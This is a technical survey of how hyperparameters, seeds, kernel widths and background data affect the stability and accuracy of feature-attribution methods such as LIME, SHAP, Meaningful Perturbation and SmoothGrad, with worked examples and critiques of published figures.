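Bansal and colleagues ran these tests with 50 superpixels per image. Changing the seed altered LIME's maps (see the table), and so did raising the number of copies from 500 to 1,000. On the least stable images, the SSIM between the maps at 500 and 1,000 copies was only 0.06 for GoogLeNet and 0.09 for ResNet-50.

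The HOG correlations stayed high in both tests, while SSIM was well below 1. Bansal and colleagues attributed this to the superpixels, whose outlines are the same in every run, so the maps share edges even when the superpixels' scores differ. A researcher who had used only the HOG measure would have concluded that LIME was fairly stable.

The number of superpixels affected LIME's average accuracy scores much more than the seed did. This is partly because LIME assigns one value to a whole segment, as *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* notes, so dividing the image differently changes which pixels share a score.

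### Meaningful Perturbation

In its search for a small mask that removes the evidence for a class, Meaningful Perturbation blends the image x with a blurred copy z, using a mask m that has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel:

x̄ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ z

Where the mask is 0 the original shows, and where it is 1 only the blur shows. Gradient descent then looks for the mask that minimises

λ₁‖m‖₁ + λ₂TV(m) + f(x̄)

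The first term adds up the mask's values and so keeps the blurred region small. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring values and discourages scattered dots. The last term is the probability of the class. A fine-grained mask could lower that probability by exploiting quirks of the network, so the method searches for a coarse mask, enlarges it to full size at each step, and averages f(x̄) over slightly shifted copies. The weights λ₁ and λ₂, the coarseness, the size of the shifts, the blur radius, the number of steps and the starting mask are all settings.

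Bansal and colleagues varied three of these hyperparameters. They set the blur radius to 5 and 30 as well as the default of 10. The radius determines how much the blur removes from part of the picture, since a light blur leaves shapes that a heavy blur destroys. As the radius increased, the maps for ordinary ResNet-50 tended to become noisier and more scattered, while those for the robust version became smoother and more concentrated. Comparing the two networks at a different radius could therefore lead to a different conclusion.

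Varying the number of search steps (300 by default, with alternatives of 10, 150 and 450) dramatically changed the maps for the ordinary networks. Maps for the robust networks were 1.4 times as consistent, as measured by SSIM. The search settles much sooner on a robust network, so a comparison after ten steps would be between a finished explanation and an unfinished one.

For the seed tests, Bansal and colleagues replaced the usual circular starting mask with random ones. The average SSIM for ordinary ResNet-50 was 0.72, but on one photograph it was 0.02, meaning that the five seeds produced maps with almost nothing in common.

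### What averages over a dataset hide

Papers that compare explanation methods commonly report an average score over a dataset. Bansal and colleagues found that such averages do not reveal the instability of single explanations, and some simple arithmetic shows why. Write the score of the explanation for image i at setting h as

scoreᵢ(h) = μᵢ + g(h) + eᵢ(h)

where μᵢ is the image's typical score, g(h) is a shift that the setting causes on all images alike, and eᵢ(h) is a change particular to that image. When a researcher averages over N images, g(h) survives, but the eᵢ(h) largely cancel. If they are independent, their contribution to the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of √N, which is about 42 for 1,735 images.

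Changing the LIME seed makes some explanations better and others worse, with no shift on average. For ordinary ResNet-50, the insertion score of a single explanation had a standard deviation of 0.042 across seeds. If the effects of the seed average out in this way, the mean score over the dataset would move by only about 0.001. A different seed would therefore not visibly change a published table of averages, but it could still give an individual user a very different map.

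This also helps to explain some large numbers in the study. Its introduction says that some hyperparameters cause up to 10 times more variation in accuracy than others, without naming the pair. The section to which it refers gives three ratios, all larger than 10, and all of them compare standard deviations of the *dataset-average* insertion score:

- Changing the number of superpixels in LIME caused 130.5 times as much variation as changing LIME's seed.
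- Changing the number of steps in Meaningful Perturbation caused 74 times as much variation as changing its seed.
- Changing its blur radius caused 16.6 times as much variation as changing its seed.

The study does not reconcile these ratios with the figure of 10. The ratios are so large mainly because averaging over images has removed most of the seed's effect from the denominator. A single explanation cannot vary 130.5 times as much with the number of superpixels as with the seed. The insertion score lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5, but multiplying the single-explanation figure for LIME's seed, about 0.043 on average over the four networks, by 130.5 gives 5.7. The ratios are useful for choosing a benchmark setting, since a poor number of superpixels lowers scores generally, but a doctor looking at one scan needs the variation for that scan.

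### Why robust classifiers gave steadier maps for some methods

The table shows a large gain from adversarial training for SmoothGrad and Meaningful Perturbation, which both rely on gradients. Bansal and colleagues tested the gradients directly by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each image and comparing the plain gradient maps before and after. The average Spearman correlation between the two maps was about 36 times as high for the robust networks as for the ordinary ones. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the ordinary networks' average must have been below 0.03, so the noise had almost completely reshuffled the ranking of pixels in their maps.

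That result explains much of SmoothGrad's behaviour. If the gradient is nearly the same at every noisy copy of the image, adding copies beyond the first few changes little. Meaningful Perturbation follows the gradient from step to step, so when the gradient changes slowly, searches from different starting masks end in much the same place.

Sliding Patch and LIME use no gradients. They compare the network's outputs on images with whole regions missing, and adversarial training does not prepare a network for such images. When Sliding Patch was tested over the wide range of patch sizes, robust GoogLeNet's maps were slightly steadier than the ordinary network's by SSIM (0.65 against 0.62), but robust ResNet-50's were clearly less steady (0.69 against 0.82). LIME's maps were steadier for both robust networks by SSIM, though not consistently by the other two measures. The spread of LIME's insertion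 scores hardly differed between robust and ordinary networks, at 0.043 against 0.046 for GoogLeNet and 0.042 for both versions of ResNet-50.

Bansal and colleagues offer the mismatch between pixel noise and missing regions as a hypothesis. It fits the results, but testing it properly would require training a classifier to withstand missing patches and checking whether its LIME and Sliding Patch maps become steadier. They also report that explanation accuracy varied 2.4 times less for robust networks, but this figure averages over methods that improved a lot and one that improved little.

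Adversarial training produces a different network, with accuracy 18 or 19 percentage points lower. A stable map of the new network does not explain a decision by the original, so adversarial training does not repair the original's explanations.

### Smoothing and the resemblance between two models

SmoothGrad's maps of an ordinary network become more similar to the plain gradient maps of its robust version as the number of copies increases. For one image and ResNet-50, Bansal and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.52 with no smoothing, 0.67 with 50 copies and 0.74 with 800. Averaged over the dataset, the similarity rose by a factor of up to about 1.4. Guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network, raised the average from 0.239 to 0.377. Bansal and colleagues found the same trend when they compared Integrated Gradients with the robust network's gradient multiplied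 by the input.

We cannot tell from these numbers alone whether the resemblance is misleading, as Bansal and colleagues fear, or partly genuine. Suppose the underlying patterns of the two networks have a correlation of 0.5, and one map also contains noise with the same variance as its pattern. The measured correlation is then 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. Averaging 50 copies removes nearly all the noise and raises the measured correlation to about 0.5, a factor of 1.4, without making the underlying patterns more alike. SSIM is not a correlation, so this is only an analogy, but it shows that removing noise can produce an increase of this size.

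Comparing smoothed maps of both networks would be more informative. If the two sets of maps remained easy to tell apart, smoothing would have preserved the difference between the networks. Separately, guided backpropagation is suspect because its maps stay similar even when a network's weights are random.

### Later tests and newer networks

*SAM* dates from 2020 and uses two convolutional architectures from the mid-2010s. Later work with other methods supports parts of its findings. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, started from RISE, a method that covers random parts of an image many times and averages the masks, weighted by the model's output. They varied how the method divides the image, samples and smooths the masks, and calculates the scores. The scoring formula, which most papers focus on, made little difference, but how the image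 was divided and whether pixels or segments were scored had a significant effect. This agrees with *SAM*'s finding that superpixels matter, although both results rely on proxy scores.

*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) tested 2,592 configurations of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. The method's γ setting controls how much it discounts negative contributions. The effect of γ depended on the layer's position and on the metric used to judge the result, so a single figure for the method's sensitivity to γ would have been misleading.

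*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) ran the three best-performing image methods with hyperparameters on ImageNet, each at three realistic combinations of settings. Most changes in the evaluation scores were not statistically significant. The exception was a noise width in Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients, which made explanations less complex and raised their robustness scores. This does not contradict *SAM*, because scores can stay the same even when the maps change.

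*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) also found that the effect of the settings differed considerably between individual inputs. It studied a method that uses random masks to explain why a model places two items, such as two images or an image and a caption, close together or far apart. More masks made the maps more stable, and finer masks needed more samples. Comparing an image with a caption took more masks than comparing two images to reduce noise by the same amount.

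There is less evidence for vision transformers, which divide an image into squares and relate them through attention. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares attribution methods, including occlusion, LIME and RISE, on transformers and convolutional networks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) argues that training a transformer with a higher learning rate makes its attributions more sensitive to changes in the input. *SAM* suggests that this kind of sensitivity is connected to hyperparameter sensitivity, since the networks whose gradients withstood noise also gave steadier SmoothGrad maps.

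No published study seems to have repeated the whole *SAM* design on vision transformers, and *SAM*'s numbers may not hold for them. One common type splits the image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, so a 5-pixel patch can fall inside one square or straddle four. The patch's stride and alignment, which *SAM* held fixed, might then matter as much as its size.

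## LIME and SHAP: sample size, neighbourhood width and background data

LIME and SHAP both run the model on copies of the input with some features removed, so both need a sample of feature combinations and a rule for replacing the removed features. LIME also needs a kernel width. *SAM* measured how much LIME's image maps change when the random seed changes. The mathematics of the two methods explains why the maps change and which changes a larger sample would remove.

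### How LIME computes a score

LIME represents the input as d features, such as words or superpixels, each present (1) or absent (0). It builds n copies with random combinations of these features, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original.

Write zᵢⱼ for the presence of feature j in copy i, and wᵢ for the copy's weight. The fit finds the intercept b₀ and the scores b₁, …, b_d that minimise

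Σᵢ wᵢ · (f(xᵢ) − b₀ − Σⱼ bⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ · Σⱼ bⱼ²

The second term is a ridge penalty, which pulls the scores towards zero with strength λ. LIME can also keep only a few features.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses LIME for numerical tables. By default, this version divides each column into four bins with equal shares of the data. To create an altered copy of an input, it picks a bin at random for each column independently, so in a table of heights and weights it will produce people who are very tall and very light. A feature counts as present when the copy falls into the same bin as the original. Two inputs that share all their bins therefore get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model's predictions for them differ.

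The number of bins in LIME is a defining setting, and changing it can reduce a feature's score to zero. Garreau and von Luxburg show that, for a linear model, a feature's score is its coefficient times the average gap between the mean of the input's own bin and the means of the other bins. Suppose a column's values spread evenly from −10 to 10, its coefficient is 1, and the input has the value 0.1. With four bins, the means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and the score is (10 + 5 − 5)/3, or about 3.3. With five bins, the input falls into the middle one, the gaps cancel, and the score is 0. In their experiment with a ten-column linear model, moving from four bins to five sent all ten scores to nearly zero.

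### Why two seeds disagree

The copies contain no measurement error, because the model returns its exact output for each one. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) makes this point when arguing that LIME does not need a ridge penalty. Without measurement error, any reasonably varied sample would give the same scores if the model were exactly linear in the present-or-absent features. Scores differ between seeds because the model is not linear, so the linear fit changes slightly with each sample.

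A model with two features is enough to see this. Let its outputs be

f(1,1) = 1, f(0,1) = 1.2, f(1,0) = 0.8, f(0,0) = 0

where the first number in each bracket says whether feature 1 is present. No linear model passes through all four values. With equal weights and no penalty, the best one misses each of them by 0.25 and gives feature 1 a score of 0.3. That is the result for infinitely many copies. With n copies, the score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n, which is 0.05 for 100 copies, 0.025 for 400 and 0.005 for 10,000.

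The same square-root rule holds in general. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that tabular LIME's scores settle around fixed values as n grows, and that the number of copies sufficient for an error below ε is proportional to 1/ε². Their bound is too large to help choose n in practice. For ten columns, four bins, the default width and a model that outputs probabilities, it guarantees an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence only at about 10²⁰ copies. In their experiments, the average scores at the default of 5,000 copies closely matched the theory.

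Small errors are most likely to change the ranking of features when their scores are close. Suppose two features have true scores that differ by 0.02, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, LIME ranks them correctly only about 61% of the time. If these are the two highest-scoring features, a user may report the wrong one as the main reason for a prediction even though both scores are quite accurate.

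Using more perturbed copies of the input would stop LIME's explanations from varying between runs, but each copy requires a run of the model. In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) explained one photograph for Inception V3, an image classifier. To get an answer within 20 seconds, they could use only about 100 copies, and three runs at that size gave noticeably different explanations.

### Removing the randomness from SHAP

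Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, also fits a weighted linear model to random combinations of features, called coalitions. Its weights come from the formula for Shapley values, so it has no kernel width. The weights are largest for coalitions that contain almost none or almost all of the features. The sample size, or budget, is the number of coalitions sampled.

In *Shaping Up SHAP*, Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023) traced Kernel SHAP's instability to how it uses this budget. They sort the coalitions into layers. Layer 1 holds those with one feature present or one absent, layer 2 those with two present or two absent, and so on. Kernel SHAP covers the first layers completely and then samples at random from the rest. With 15 features and a budget of 1,200, it covers all 240 coalitions in layers 1 and 2 and draws the other 960 from the remaining 32,526.

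Their variant, ST-SHAP, fills layers in order as long as the budget allows. In the same example, it completes layer 3, which has 910 coalitions, and draws only the last 50 at random from layer 4. If the user sets a budget that exactly completes a layer, no coalitions are drawn at random, so every run gives the same explanation.

Kelodjou and colleagues tested Kernel SHAP and ST-SHAP on eight datasets, explaining ten inputs from each dataset 20 times. They compared the 20 sets of top features for each input using a single Jaccard index. In three runs of Kernel SHAP on one input from a dataset of bean varieties, the top four features varied. For 20 runs on that input with a budget of 200, they report an index of 0.74. The exact figure is doubtful, because their formula gives at most 0.6 for sets of four features that are not all identical. ST-SHAP had an index of 1 whenever its layers were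 complete.

Using complete layers soon takes a lot of computation. A spam dataset with 57 features needs 3,306 coalitions for the first two layers and 61,826 for the first three. Kelodjou and colleagues therefore also propose stopping after layer 1, which needs only two coalitions per feature. Each feature's score is then the average of two effects, adding it to an empty input and removing it from the full one, plus an equal share of the correction that makes the scores sum to the right total.

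This shortcut gives the same result for every seed, so changing the seed can't reveal that it no longer computes SHAP values. Suppose a model has four features and outputs 1 if at least two of the first three are present and 0 otherwise. Adding any one feature to an empty input changes nothing, and neither does removing any one from the full input. All the averages are therefore 0, and the correction assigns 1/4 to each feature. The exact Shapley values are 1/3 for each of the first three features and 0 for the fourth, which the model ignores.

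The shortcut's accuracy on real data varied widely. For the Boston housing data, its scores accounted for 98 to 99% of the variance in the exact SHAP values. The average was only 2% for a random forest on credit card data and slightly below zero for a support vector machine on the bean data, which is worse than giving every feature the same score. The shortcut preserved the order of the features better, with average rank correlations (Kendall's τ) between 0.64 and 1.

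Kelodjou and colleagues conclude that ST-SHAP does not compromise fidelity, but their main test compares the linear fit with the model on the same coalitions used to produce the fit. This test is easier when the fit uses fewer layers, and fidelity did tend to fall on the bean data as the budget grew. Their separate comparison with exact SHAP values is better evidence, and in it the full ST-SHAP was about as accurate as Kernel SHAP.

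DLIME removes the randomness from LIME by replacing the random copies with real training examples from the neighbourhood of the input. Visani and colleagues object that DLIME may approximate the model badly where the training data are sparse. Using a fixed sample makes repeated runs agree, but they all share any error in that sample.

### Kernel width can reverse a score

Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, but the effect of the kernel width does not. In the two-feature model, let the squared distance of a copy from the original be the number of missing features. Copies that lack one feature then have the weight u = exp(−1/σ²), and the copy that lacks both has the weight u². With unlimited copies and no penalty, the score of feature 1 is

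b₁ = [f(1,1) − f(0,1)] − I · u/(1 + u), where I = f(1,1) − f(0,1) − f(1,0) + f(0,0)

The quantity I measures the interaction between the features, or how much the effect of one depends on the other. Here it is −1, so b₁ = −0.2 + u/(1 + u), and feature 2 always scores 0.4 more than feature 1.

| Kernel width σ | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| towards 0 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.18 | 0.22 |
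| 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| towards infinity | 0.30 | 0.70 |

LIME gives feature 1 a negative weight at small widths and a positive weight at large widths. Both ends of the table correspond to established attribution methods. The narrow limit is leave-one-out, the change in output when only that feature is removed, which is also what occlusion measures. The wide limit is the Banzhaf value, a feature's average effect over all combinations of the other features. Feature 1 has an effect of −0.2 when feature 2 is present and 0.8 when it is absent, and its Banzhaf value is the average of the two. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) describes leave-one-out, Banzhaf and Shapley values as different weighted sums of the same model outputs. Changing the kernel width moves LIME between the first two.

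The score of −0.2 describes what would happen if feature 1 alone were removed, and 0.3 is the feature's typical contribution. A user who only wants to know whether feature 1 "supports" the prediction has no reason to prefer a width of 0.5 to one of 2, and so can't safely rely on either sign.

The two-feature model is a case of tabular LIME with two bins per column, so it proves that signs can flip in tabular LIME. Garreau and von Luxburg also found a sign flip in a trained model. They ran LIME 100 times on a kernel regressor (a smooth non-linear model) trained on wine data, with 1,000 copies per run and a range of widths. One of the first four features changed sign as the width grew. They call this worrying because a feature that flips may be among the few that a user sees.

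The width matters only for some models. If I is zero, the width drops out of the formula, and Garreau and von Luxburg prove more generally that tabular LIME's scores for a linear model do not depend on it. The same reasoning covers a text classifier that adds up one number for each word in a sentence, because it is already linear in LIME's features and an unpenalised fit recovers the same numbers at any width. Width makes little difference for such a model because its words hardly interact, so a user should not expect the same from a model in which the effect of "good" depends on whether "not" is present.

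### What counts as a small width, and what the default does

Published widths are hard to compare because papers define them differently. Ribeiro and colleagues weight samples by exp(−D²/σ²), Garreau and von Luxburg use exp(−D²/(2ν²)), and Visani and colleagues use exp(−D²/kw), without squaring the width. A width of 2 in these three conventions corresponds to a σ of 2, 2.83 and 1.41, respectively, in Ribeiro and colleagues' formula.

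Sources disagree about LIME's default neighbourhood width. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, give it as 0.75 for tabular data and note that LIME does not explain the number. Garreau and von Luxburg give it as √(0.75d), where d is the number of columns. The two values differ for every table, so anyone who reports using "the default width" should state the number.

The default width, as Garreau and von Luxburg give it, hardly restricts the neighbourhood. For any number of columns d, a copy that differs from the original in every column still has weight exp(−d/(1.5d)), about 0.51. They recommend large widths because these give stable scores and are far from the range where signs tend to flip. That is reasonable if the goal is stability, but LIME stops being local at large widths. As the width approaches infinity, tabular LIME's score for a feature depends only on how the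 model's average output changes when that feature stays in its bin and all the others vary freely.

In *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations*, Bladen, Cutler and colleagues (2024) drew three features uniformly between −1 and 1 and set the outcome to 1 only if the first two were both above −1/3. When the second feature is below that threshold, the first cannot affect the outcome, but LIME's scores for a random forest trained on these data did not show this difference. The wide limit would produce the same failure. With the ten bins they used, and a model that had learned the rule perfectly, any input whose first feature lies well above the threshold would get a score of about 0.25 for that feature, whatever the value of the second. Bladen and colleagues add that LIME can often detect such local effects after tuning, but that users seldom know the true interactions and so cannot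 tell when they have tuned it correctly.

### Why scores vanish at very small widths

Choosing a very small neighbourhood width to make an explanation more local can reduce every score to zero. This happened when Gaudel and colleagues used a width of 0.1 to explain a random forest trained on wine data. Changing the width from 0.75 to 100 only reordered the features.

Without a penalty, LIME's scores tend to the leave-one-out effect as the width shrinks, as in the table above. Garreau and von Luxburg state that these unpenalised scores tend to zero, but that cannot be right in general, because their own formula for linear models does not contain the width. Their experiments used LIME's default penalty of λ = 1, which does make scores vanish as the width shrinks.

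In the two-feature model, about 1,250 of 5,000 copies lack only feature 1, and these copies show what feature 1 does. At σ = 0.25 each has a weight of about 0.0000001, and together they weigh 0.00014. The penalty of 1 is about 7,000 times larger, so it shrinks the score from −0.2 to about −0.00003. Visani and colleagues show the same distortion on a curve and recommend ordinary least squares instead. At the default width the copies' combined weight is in the thousands, and Garreau and von Luxburg observe that a penalty of 1 then makes virtually no difference.

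Even without the penalty, LIME can have too few copies close to the input. If it keeps or removes each feature with equal probability, 5,000 copies of an input with 10 features will include about 49 with exactly one feature removed. With 20 features, the expected number is about 0.1. A very narrow kernel gives nearly all the weight to such nearby copies, but the sample will usually contain none.

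Gaudel and colleagues fix this with s-LIME, which draws the copies at the scale of the chosen width instead of drawing them first and weighting them afterwards. To make this possible, s-LIME lets features be partly present, for example by fading a superpixel towards black. As the width shrinks, the scores approach the gradient with respect to the features instead of collapsing. The method does not apply to text because words cannot be partly present.

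In their comparison, each method used the width that gave it the best average R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the linear fit accounts for. On a dataset of light curves from stars, s-LIME reached 0.87 for a deep network and LIME reached 0.44. s-LIME's advantage mostly disappeared for decision trees and random forests. The output of these models is constant within each of many small regions, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere, and an extremely local explanation should have only zero coefficients. Some of the zeros for the wine model may therefore have been correct.

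s-LIME also leaves open which width to use. For three inputs to the deep network, the best values were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, a range of 200 to 1.

### The trade-off between fit and stability

OptiLIME chooses a width for each input separately. Visani and colleagues expect a small width to improve the fit, because a linear model should fit a curved function better over a short stretch than over a long one. They also expect a small width to make the scores vary more between runs, because a short stretch contains few heavily weighted copies and a line through points close together has an uncertain slope.

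They tested this on a single-feature example. They took 20 points between 0 and 10 from the function x·sin(x) + 10, fitted a degree-5 polynomial, and treated the polynomial as the model to explain. They then ran LIME at many widths and recorded R² and an index of how well the coefficients from repeated runs agreed. For all 20 points, R² fell and the index rose as the width grew.

OptiLIME uses this pattern to set the width. The user chooses a minimum R², such as 0.9, and OptiLIME automatically searches for the largest width that still reaches it. If the pattern holds, that width gives the most stable scores available at that level of fit.

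There is little evidence that widening LIME's kernel always lowers fit and raises stability. Gaudel and colleagues found that fit could get worse at small widths and did not always change in one direction. The regularisation penalty probably explains part of the conflict with one-feature results, and the shortage of perturbed samples near the instance another part, since a single feature is easy to sample densely. Stability need not rise with width either. In the unpenalised two-feature model, the variation between random seeds approaches zero as the kernel narrows, because every combination of features appears in the sample and the linear model can pass exactly through the three that matter.

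The method also replaces the width setting with a target R², and Visani and colleagues describe 0.9 only as a "reasonable level". R² is easier to interpret than a width, and a user can set the target before seeing any scores. However, R² is measured on each width's own neighbourhood, so an R² of 0.9 can mean a good fit to a tiny region for one input and to a large one for another.

Using different neighbourhood widths for different people affects comparisons between their explanations. Visani and colleagues explained a model of the risk of death for two individuals from an American health survey with 79 features. In the explanations, one more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 for a 49-year-old. OptiLIME used a smaller width for the younger person, and that person's scores were less stable. The model may well treat age differently at 49 and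 at 65, but some of the gap could come from the difference in widths. Running both explanations at both widths would separate the two causes.

### What a prior adds

Zhao and colleagues take another route to stability. BayLIME combines LIME's estimate with a prior, an expectation about the scores that the user supplies in advance. For a single feature and copies of equal weight w, the result is

b = (λμ + αwn · b̂)/(λ + αwn)

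where μ is the prior score, b̂ is the estimate from the n copies, λ is now the confidence in the prior, and α is the precision of the copies. The result is a weighted average. If λ/α is 200 and w is 1, the prior supplies two thirds of the score at 100 copies and one sixth at 1,000.

The prior's contribution does not change with the seed. With 100 copies in this example, the variation between seeds falls to a third of LIME's, but so does the influence of the copies, which are the only source of information about how the model treats this particular input. As in the earlier case of the bright disc, a method can become stable by depending less on the model.

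Experiments confirm that BayLIME's advantages over LIME come from informative priors. Zhao and colleagues repeated explanations 200 times on a housing dataset and found that BayLIME without an informative prior was no more consistent than LIME. With an informative prior, the feature rankings agreed better when the sample size n was small. To test sensitivity to kernel width, they drew 5,000 random pairs of widths and divided the change in the explanation by the change in width. Only the versions with informative priors were clearly less sensitive than LIME.

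In these two tests, the prior was the average of earlier LIME explanations of similar inputs, which were themselves computed at some width. Changing the width only for the new input therefore understates the method's dependence on width. A fairer test would recompute the prior at each width. In the formula, w approaches zero at very small widths, so the user gets the prior back almost unchanged.

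A good prior can improve BayLIME's accuracy. Zhao and colleagues tested this on image classifiers with a planted backdoor, a small pattern that forces a particular answer, so they knew which region the explanation should highlight. They took the prior from an automatic backdoor detector. For the first classifier, the detector's guess was close to the pattern but did not overlap it, and the overlap between the highlighted region and the true one rose only from 0.385 with LIME to 0.406 with BayLIME. For the second, it rose from 0.599 to 0.637. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad", but reply that every Bayesian method depends on good priors. That is true, but a user therefore cannot treat BayLIME's stability as a sign that its scores are right.

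### How many background examples SHAP needs

SHAP replaces absent features with values from background data. The user chooses which population to draw the background examples from and how many to draw. Once the population is fixed, the number of examples controls how precise SHAP's estimates are.

SHAP's official documentation suggests using 100 random training examples as background data. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, tested whether this is enough. They trained a small neural network on 70% of 44,918 intensive-care admission records to predict death in hospital, then explained its predictions for the other 30%. For each background size between 100 and 1,000, they drew 100 different random backgrounds and recomputed the SHAP values with each.

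The variance of the SHAP values, summed over the 21 listed variables, fell by a factor of about 13 when the number of examples rose from 100 to 1,000. The square-root rule predicts a factor of 10. The variance for age fell from 153 to 11.

Yuan and colleagues also ranked the variables by total importance over all patients and compared the rankings from different backgrounds. They split each ranking into quarters and applied two measures. The Jaccard index measures how much the variables in a given quarter overlap between two rankings. The other measure, adapted from the BLEU score for machine translation, measures how often the same variables follow each other in the same order.

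| Background examples | Jaccard index, average | BLEU, average | BLEU, top quarter | BLEU, second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.432 | 0.478 | 0.269 |
| 500 | 0.904 | 0.557 | 0.594 | 0.387 |
| 1,000 | 0.924 | 0.644 | 0.657 | 0.476 |

So even 100 examples mostly identify which variables belong near the top, but not their order. The BLEU scores overstate the agreement, because the formula takes a fourth root and a single matching pair of adjacent variables is enough to give a quarter of the ranking a score of about 0.7. A score of 0.269 therefore means that in most comparisons the second quarter shared no such pair. The bottom quarter was the most stable at every size.

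The study covers one dataset and one network, and Yuan and colleagues do not claim to have found an optimal background size. They recommend using as large a background as computing resources allow. The main obstacle is computation, which grows in proportion to the number of background examples. Kernel SHAP runs the model on every background example for each coalition it samples. With 15 features, the recommended budget is 2,078 coalitions, so explaining one prediction against 100 background examples takes about 208,000 runs of the model.

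Background noise in SHAP also differs from seed noise in LIME because users usually draw one background sample and keep it for the whole dataset, while LIME draws new random samples for every input. If the patients in that background sample are a year too old on average, a linear model's age scores will all be off by the same amount in the same direction. Explaining more patients will not average this out, and a single run does not reveal it.

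### Which background to use

The choice of population changes the question. For a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the input's value and the background average. Let the model be f(x) = 2x, where x is a person's age, and explain its output of 80 for someone aged 40:

- With a background whose average age is 30, the score is 2 · (40 − 30) = +20.
- With a background whose average age is 50, it is 2 · (40 − 50) = −20.
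- With a background whose average age is 40, it is 0, although age is the only thing the model uses.

A larger background sample does not make these answers agree. If ages in the first population have a standard deviation of 15 years, the +20 has a typical error of 3 with a background of 100 people and about 1 with 1,000. The other two populations will still give −20 and 0.

All three are correct, but each makes a comparison with a different group. A statement such as "age lowered the risk" is incomplete unless it names that group. If an insurer asks why a customer pays more than its other customers, the background data should consist of those other customers. Integrated Gradients has the same issue, except that its baseline is a single reference input instead of a population.

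Some ways of saving computation also change the population. Yuan and colleagues mention drawing the background from dense regions of the data or summarising it by clustering. For example, if the model is f(x) = x² and the background contains the values 0 and 20, the average output is 200, so an input of 20 scores 400 − 200 = 200. Replacing the two values with their mean, 10, lowers the reference output to 100 and raises the score to 300. This kind of summary leaves the scores of a linear model unchanged but can change those of other models, so users should check it against the full background on a few inputs.

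Users must also choose how to fill in absent features. The usual rule draws their values from the background data without regard to the features that are present, while the alternative draws only values that plausibly occur with them. If two columns are always equal and the model uses only the first, the usual rule gives all the credit to the first column, and the alternative splits it evenly. Lin and colleagues show that two models that agree on all realistic inputs always get the same attributions under the alternative. They may get different attributions under the usual rule, because it also tests the models on combinations of values that never occur.

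Lin and colleagues cite work in which researchers modified models to hide their reliance on sensitive features from LIME and SHAP, and later work that exposed the hidden features by filling in values conditionally. However, conditional values are harder to estimate, and estimating them introduces further errors and settings. An auditor who suspects that a model was built to deceive has good reason to accept these drawbacks, while someone debugging their own model may prefer to know which column the model actually uses.

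## SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients: noise width and reference input

LIME and SHAP compare the model's outputs on altered copies of the input. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients use the model's slopes instead, but they also look beyond the input itself. Each method averages the gradient over a set of inputs, and the user's main setting chooses the set. One formula covers both:

scoreᵢ = mᵢ · E[∂f/∂xᵢ(z)], with z drawn from a distribution P

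E stands for the average over z, and mᵢ is a multiplier. For SmoothGrad, P is a Gaussian cloud of width σ around the input x, and mᵢ is 1. For Integrated Gradients, P spreads evenly along the straight line from the baseline x′ to x, and mᵢ is xᵢ − x′ᵢ. A computer can take only finitely many gradients, so in practice the two formulas are

SmoothGradᵢ ≈ (1/n) · Σⱼ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x + εⱼ), with each εⱼ drawn from N(0, σ²)

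IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/K) · Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + (k/K)(x − x′)), with k from 1 to K

The number of copies n and the number of steps K set only the precision, while σ and x′ define what the method computes.

### A slope that changes sign with the noise width

The function f(x) = x − 0.1 sin(20x) is a rising line with a small, fast ripple. Its derivative is 1 − 2cos(20x), so the gradient explanation of its output at x = 0 is −1. SmoothGrad averages the derivative over copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise ε of width σ added. The average of cos(20ε) is exp(−200σ²), so with unlimited copies SmoothGrad returns 1 − 2exp(−200σ²).

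| Noise width σ | Averaged slope |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | −1.00 |
| 0.02 | −0.85 |
| 0.05 | −0.21 |
| 0.059 | about 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 |

Both signs are correct, but the narrow averages describe small changes in x and the wide ones describe larger changes. Raising x from 0 by less than about 0.095 lowers the output, and raising it by more than that increases the output.

With unlimited copies, SmoothGrad's score is also the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, which replaces f(x) with the average of f over the cloud around x. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that Seo and colleagues concluded that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient of the prediction function. That is true in the sense that the model's own gradient stays as rough as before, and the smooth map is the gradient of the blurred model.

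SmoothGrad's averaging removes the ripple in f because the ripple is fast. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives a common account of why SmoothGrad works, in which the added noise and the noise in the gradient cancel out while the main signal remains. That account doesn't fit f, which contains no noise. Its slope at 0 is exactly −1, and the ripple is as much a part of the function as the line. Whether a user should want the ripple removed depends on the size of the changes they care about.

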